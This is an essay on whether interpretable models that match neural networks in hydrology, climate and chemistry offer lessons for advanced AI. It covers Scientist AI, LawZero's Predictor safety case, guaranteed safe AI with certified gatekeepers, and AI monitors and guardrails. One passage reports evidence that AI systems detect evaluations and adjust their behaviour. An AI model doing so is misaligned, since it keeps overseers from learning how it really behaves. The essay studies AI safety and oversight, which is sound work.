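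Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in their readable models. Steerling is much closer to GPT-3 in scale, with about a quarter of its training compute. But Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, roughly 500 times Steerling's training compute.

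Even a penalty that stays constant as models grow could matter at that scale. If a concept module raised total loss by 2% and the exponent were 0.06, matching an ordinary model would take about 40% more computation. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, that extra computation would be about 200 times what Guide Labs used to train Steerling.

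## Do the scientific results carry over to advanced AI?

If readable models can match neural networks at predicting rivers and climate, perhaps developers could also make advanced AI readable without losing much capability. Advanced AI here means general systems that match or exceed human experts in most subjects. The argument has three premises:

1. In several sciences, interpretable-by-design models are about as accurate as unconstrained ones.
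2. They are accurate because the things they predict have a simple structure that people can find and write down.
3. The tasks of advanced AI have such a structure too.

If all three are true, developers should be able to build readable advanced AI at little cost in accuracy.

The evidence for equal accuracy is mixed. CaRT+ and linear pattern scaling compare well with neural networks, but the ten-parameter cloud equation has nearly twice the error of the best neural network. The argument also works only if "readable" means the same thing in the premises and the conclusion, but many of the constraints that preserved accuracy, such as conservative forces, guaranteed a property of the model without making it readable.

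A structured model can also be accurate without having the right structure. Scarce or noisy data can favour a simple but false model, and the neural network in a hybrid model can compensate for a bad structure, as happened with the nonsensical river model. Any advantage that depends on scarce data should shrink in a language model trained on trillions of words.

The premise about advanced AI's own tasks is the least certain. Known physical laws helped the scientists in several ways, and general AI has only partial substitutes for those laws.

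### What physical law supplies

A hydrologist can require a model to conserve water before seeing any data, because real water is conserved. No comparable law determines which sentence should come next in a text. Exact rules cover parts of what general AI does. A programming language defines what each instruction does, and a proof checker accepts only valid steps. Probability theory applies to every subject, since the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one. But this constraint is weak, because a system that gives a false claim a probability of 90% and its denial 10% still satisfies it. Similarly, the single-bucket hybrid conserved water without containing any theory of runoff.

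Physics also gives variables names and units. The water in a soil store is measured in millimetres, so anyone can compare it with rainfall and notice an impossible value. Steerling-8B's concepts have names, but a strength of 0.9 for "legal language" has no unit and does not have to balance against any other quantity.

Scientists can check a named variable with an instrument, such as a soil-moisture sensor. Some variables in a language model are also easy to check, such as whether a text is in French, but nobody has an instrument that detects whether a system is trying to mislead its user. Researchers can create test situations in which they know the right answer, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, a problem that does not arise when measuring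 soil moisture.

Finally, the scientific tasks are narrow. CaRT+ predicts only streamflow, and the cloud equation has only five inputs. A general AI system has to handle almost any text, and even Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in language tasks.

### Interpretation depends on prior knowledge

Even a short, accurate equation may not tell people much. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that scientists can interpret an equation only if they can connect it to something they already know. Their main example is a formula that an automated search might fit to data:

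u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

Suppose λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1. The prediction u then rises to 10 at F = 10 and falls to 7.5 at F = 15. If F is the force on the end of a beam and u is how far the end moves, an engineer will recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer. The engineer also knows that pushing harder does not make a beam spring back, so the formula must be wrong beyond F = 10.

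Now let F be a student's hours of study and u the student's exam result relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but neither of its terms has an obvious meaning. The fall in results after ten hours could reflect exhaustion or be an accident of the fit.

In another example, a search finds an equation for how a substance moves through a fluid. Three of its terms represent familiar processes: the flow carries the substance along, the substance spreads out, and it reacts. The fourth multiplies the concentration by the magnitude of its gradient. Scientists can calculate this term but don't know what process it represents. Similarly, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but scientists could not explain them until Newton derived them from gravity about 70 years later.

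Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 papers on the automated discovery of equations and found that all treated short equations as interpretable, while only two also considered physical meaning. They call a model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model derived that way. A newly discovered basic principle cannot meet this standard, so they question whether a machine's discoveries can be both novel and interpretable.

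This is a serious problem for the transfer argument. Advanced AI would be most useful, and hardest to check, where its output goes beyond what people already know. Even if it produced a new theory in plain words, readers might be unable to judge whether the theory is true.

However, Rowan and Doostan wrote their definition for scientists who want to explain nature, and they note that safety and trust are concerns for people who apply science. A safety inspector may only need to predict what a system will do, and Kepler's laws predicted the positions of planets before anyone could explain why the laws held. The definition is also too broad for an inspector because it counts a neural network as interpretable if the network fills a known role, such as calculating the energy stored in a stretched material, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

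### The bitter lesson and competition

Even if a readable structure exists, building it into the model might be a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform methods based on human knowledge.

The best-known case is chess, where the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

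Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Built-in knowledge helps when computing power is limited, but it eventually holds a method back as computing power grows. The classic theories of risky choice similarly lost their lead as datasets grew.

Molecular modelling directly tests Sutton's argument, because he includes symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. The results only partly support him. Large potentials can learn rotational symmetry from data, but nearly all still build in other symmetries, and equivariance often saves computation. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks build in convolution (applying the same operation across an image) and certain invariances.

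His argument is therefore much stronger against approximate human ideas than against exact laws. This is a problem for language models that depend on named concepts, because the names come from human categories and nobody knows whether those are the right ones. But all his examples concern performance, so they do not show that a readable system would be a bad choice for someone who also wants to inspect it.

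Competition makes even a modest disadvantage hard to accept. If a readable model needs more computation to match an ordinary one, its developer has to spend more than its rivals or release a weaker product. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names competitive pressure as one reason a developer might be less cautious about safety. A company might therefore choose an opaque model even if its managers would prefer that every company built readable ones.

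### Searching for structure, and reading only parts

One reply is that people do not have to design the readable structure themselves. Sutton wants AI agents that can make discoveries, and his argument is compatible with their discovering a readable model. Xia used agents this way to refine CaRT+, and the refined model is still a set of equations.

But that search had advantages that a search for readable general AI would lack. Physical laws limited the changes the agents could make, a single score measured success, and a new candidate took only hours to build and train. The agents would also need a way to score readability. If they only minimised the number of parameters, they could produce a small model that nobody understands.

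A system can also be readable in parts, as NeuralGCM is. An AI system could similarly use ordinary code to decide when to search the web or run a program, and use the network only for predictions. The danger is that the opaque network ends up determining most of what the system does. If the code passes on the network's answer without checking it, reading the code doesn't explain the answer. Developers can also build narrower systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that most scientific investigations concern one field, so specialised AI may be enough for many of them.

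Safety may also justify some loss of accuracy. People can more easily correct a model they can read, as Grundner and colleagues did with their cloud equation. The trade is harder to justify when safety depends on accuracy. If one monitor catches 99% of an AI system's harmful actions and a readable monitor catches 97%, the first misses 10 of every 1,000 and the second misses 30. The readable monitor is better only if people can use it to prevent more than 20 additional harmful actions, for example by finding its blind spots. The scientific comparisons measure the loss of accuracy but rarely measure this benefit.

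### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a general system modelled on how scientists work. Its main parts would be a *world model*, which writes down theories about causes and effects, and an *inference machine*, a neural network that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help researchers, or serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

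Scientist AI would keep many theories in play and weight each one by its simplicity and its fit to the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data under the theory

Suppose theory B is three bits longer than theory A, which makes B one-eighth as likely as A before considering the data. If B makes the observed data 4 times as probable as A does, A ends up twice as likely as B. Theory A implies that a proposed action has a 1% chance of causing harm, and theory B implies 40%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%. Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, gives (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 14%, so a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would stop this one.

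The two-part division reflects a common situation in science, where a law is short but its consequences are hard to calculate. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Quantum mechanics has compact equations, but predicting the behaviour of molecules from them takes compute-intensive simulations or opaque networks such as interatomic potentials.

The same would often be true of Scientist AI. Its designers say that the inference machine need not be as interpretable as the theories, and that many individual answers will remain hard to interpret unless users ask for more detailed explanations. They still expect the whole system to be much more interpretable than a single large network and to predict at least as well. They reason that causal theories should generalise well and that the world model can generate as much training data as the inference machine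 needs.

Bengio and colleagues argued for this but did not give a measured comparison. Researchers had tried the methods only on specialised theories, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that AI with an explicit world model has been most successful in games and simulations, where the rules are known, and generally less successful when it has to learn the world model.

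Scientist AI thus assumes that short theories can explain most of what people will ask about. Rowan and Doostan call this belief an article of faith even within science, and point to complex natural systems that don't reduce to a small set of principles. When no short theory fits, the world model's theory could include a specialised neural network. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe this as a last resort, but nobody knows how often a general system would need it.

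### The safety case for Scientist AI

In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for one component, the Predictor (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). Before training, a separate process would rewrite most sources as records of what people said. If a web page contains the claim X, the training data would state that a particular author wrote X on a particular date. The Predictor would estimate the truth of X as a separate variable. The designers hope the system will then explain human writing instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers.

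The main mathematical result limits the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers imagine grouping all possible Predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, counted as they occur before training. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours those errors. Both arguments concern an idealised design, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

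The bound does not require the Predictor to be interpretable. The system can produce explanations made of plain statements, but a neural network estimates the probability of each statement. The researchers accept that the network might hold beliefs that it cannot express as such statements. They plan to make the explanations contribute to the predictions during training and to penalise inconsistent probabilities. This should make it harder for the network to attach a plausible but irrelevant explanation to its answer.

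LawZero announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but the paper does not establish this in practice. It treats the Predictor's accuracy relative to competing systems as a separate question that depends on further assumptions, and it gives only a list of requirements for rewriting the training data. It also does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of AI agents that use the Predictor. Later in July 2026, LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Those evaluations could begin to show how much accuracy, if any, the design loses.

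### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach, called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings and a specification of acceptable behaviour. The AI's outputs would need a certificate, which is evidence that they meet the specification in that model. A separate program could check the certificate.

For example, suppose an AI controls a small power grid that should run at 50 hertz. The specification requires any deviation of up to 0.8 hertz to shrink to 0.1 hertz or less within three steps. If a checker can prove that the controller at least halves every such deviation at each step, the largest possible deviation falls from 0.8 hertz to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, so the controller meets the specification even if nobody understands how it chooses its actions.

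Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme based on this idea, describes more general certificates of the same kind. One is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, such as the square of the deviation in the power-grid example. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. An AI could therefore do the search while people rely on a small, trusted checker.

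Guaranteed safe AI takes explicit models from science, along with the idea of a property that holds for every input. The AI itself may remain opaque, but people must be able to read the model of the world and the specification. Ammann notes that trust increasingly rests on these two as proofs grow. The approach assumes that the model includes everything relevant to the specification. If a generator can fail in a way that the model omits, the proof does not cover that failure. Physical law helps engineers model a power grid, but no similarly reliable model predicts how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice.

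The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched the programme in 2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that leading AI models could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for allowing powerful AI to operate only behind a "gatekeeper" providing such guarantees. Both aims have since changed.

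In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its work on specialised machine learning because general models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. This is a small example of the pattern Sutton describes. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

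Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites the formally verified seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software is well suited to this approach because a programming language has exact rules, much as physics does for energy and mass. Climate modelling and epidemiology could come later, but Ammann says the goal there may have to change from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Consistency is a much weaker property: the climate emulator ACE2.1 was consistent but still missed most of the warming over land.

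### Editing climate emulators after training

Developers could instead leave a model unconstrained and try to understand it afterwards. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI agents can take this approach. Under human supervision, the agents ran experiments, recorded predictions in advance and checked one another's results.

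The agents changed 497 groups of weights in 21 networks, one group at a time, usually reducing the weights by 10%, and measured the effect on the next forecast. In the emulator ACE2-ERA5, changing each group produced a characteristic pattern of effects across 50 output variables and six regions. Patterns measured on two dates in 1979 were enough to correctly identify all 28 distinct groups from their average responses in 2001, whereas guessing would have identified about one.

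This did not explain what the weights do. Randomly changing a group of weights also produced repeatable patterns, but they differed from the patterns the agents got by shrinking those weights. A pattern could therefore show which weights someone had changed, if the type of change was known, without identifying any physical process.

The patterns also became much less useful over time. The team recorded 41 predictions about how particular changes would affect year-long simulations, and twelve passed every check. One of the twelve was that weakening a direct link between the emulator's input and its final stage would cool the lower atmosphere in the tropics during the first month. By the end of that month, the effects of four of the six changes resembled another change's original pattern more closely than their own. After a year, random changes typically affected the climate about as much as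 deliberate ones.

Despite this limited understanding, the team reduced errors in three emulators.

| Emulator | Original problem | Change to the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Simulations broke down after about four months | Halved six columns that adjust winds near the top of the atmosphere | With an added pressure correction, six of six runs stayed within broad limits for 20 years; none of six unedited runs did so beyond four years |
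| DLESyM | Arctic air 5.8–7.1 °C too warm | Recalculated part of the ocean network | Arctic air 0.5–2.0 °C too warm |
| Pangu-Weather | Surface air 2.1 °C too cold after 60 days | Adjusted 6,144 weights that produce surface temperature | Surface air 0.8 °C too cold |

The NeuralGCM result is the most convincing. In a one-year test, halving the six columns kept the winds stable, while three random changes of the same size to the same columns each caused instability within 110 days. However, one of the edited 20-year runs developed an unrealistically cold northern polar region.

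The other repairs had clearer limits. The edited DLESyM runs each failed between 9 and 26 of 80 climate checks, most of which tested for larger seasonal errors. In ten-day tests of Pangu-Weather, adding constant warming after every forecast step worked at least as well as the edit. The edit's success is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had found the cause of the cooling. Pantiukhin and colleagues also tried to improve ten-day forecasts in seven weather models, and none of their edits met the standard they had set in advance.

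Some of the success depended on structure that developers built in before training. NeuralGCM's network sends its wind corrections to the physical core, so the researchers knew which columns affected which winds. They could also compare every result with a detailed record of past weather. A language model's outputs are also labeled, but with words rather than physical quantities, and no similar record shows how an advanced AI should behave in every situation. Post hoc interpretation faces many of the same obstacles as interpretability by design.

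### Which lessons carry over

The amount of accuracy that interpretable models lose in science is a poor guide to how much they would lose in advanced AI. It depends on the amount of data, the noise, the inputs and how hard researchers searched for a good structure. Even the same percentage gap can take much more computation to close in a language model than in an interatomic potential. The success of CaRT+ on a narrow task doesn't let us estimate how much accuracy would be lost in a system that has to write software, give medical advice and discuss philosophy.

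The methods carry over much better than the results, because they do not depend on a physical law. Developers of a concept bottleneck could adapt the test that used the nonsensical river model by shuffling the labels among their concepts, retraining the model and checking whether its accuracy falls. If accuracy does not fall, it is no evidence that the original names mean anything. Researchers could similarly replace Scientist AI's explanations with irrelevant ones to find out whether its answers depend on them.

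Hydrologists also learned more by leaving out whole regions than by leaving out random rivers. An AI developer could leave out a whole language or subject, though it is hard to be sure that a very large collection of text contains no trace of it. Random changes, like those in the emulator study, are also a useful control when editing a language model. If a random edit of the same size has the same effect, the chosen weights may have no special role.

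The emulator study also shows why test length matters. Changing the CO₂ input barely affected a single six-hour forecast in ACE2-ERA5. In a long simulation with a related emulator, holding CO₂ constant removed about 86% of a 20-year trend in the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere, which rises as the air below it warms. An AI agent may take thousands of steps to complete a task, so testing one answer at a time could miss an influence that builds up in the same way.
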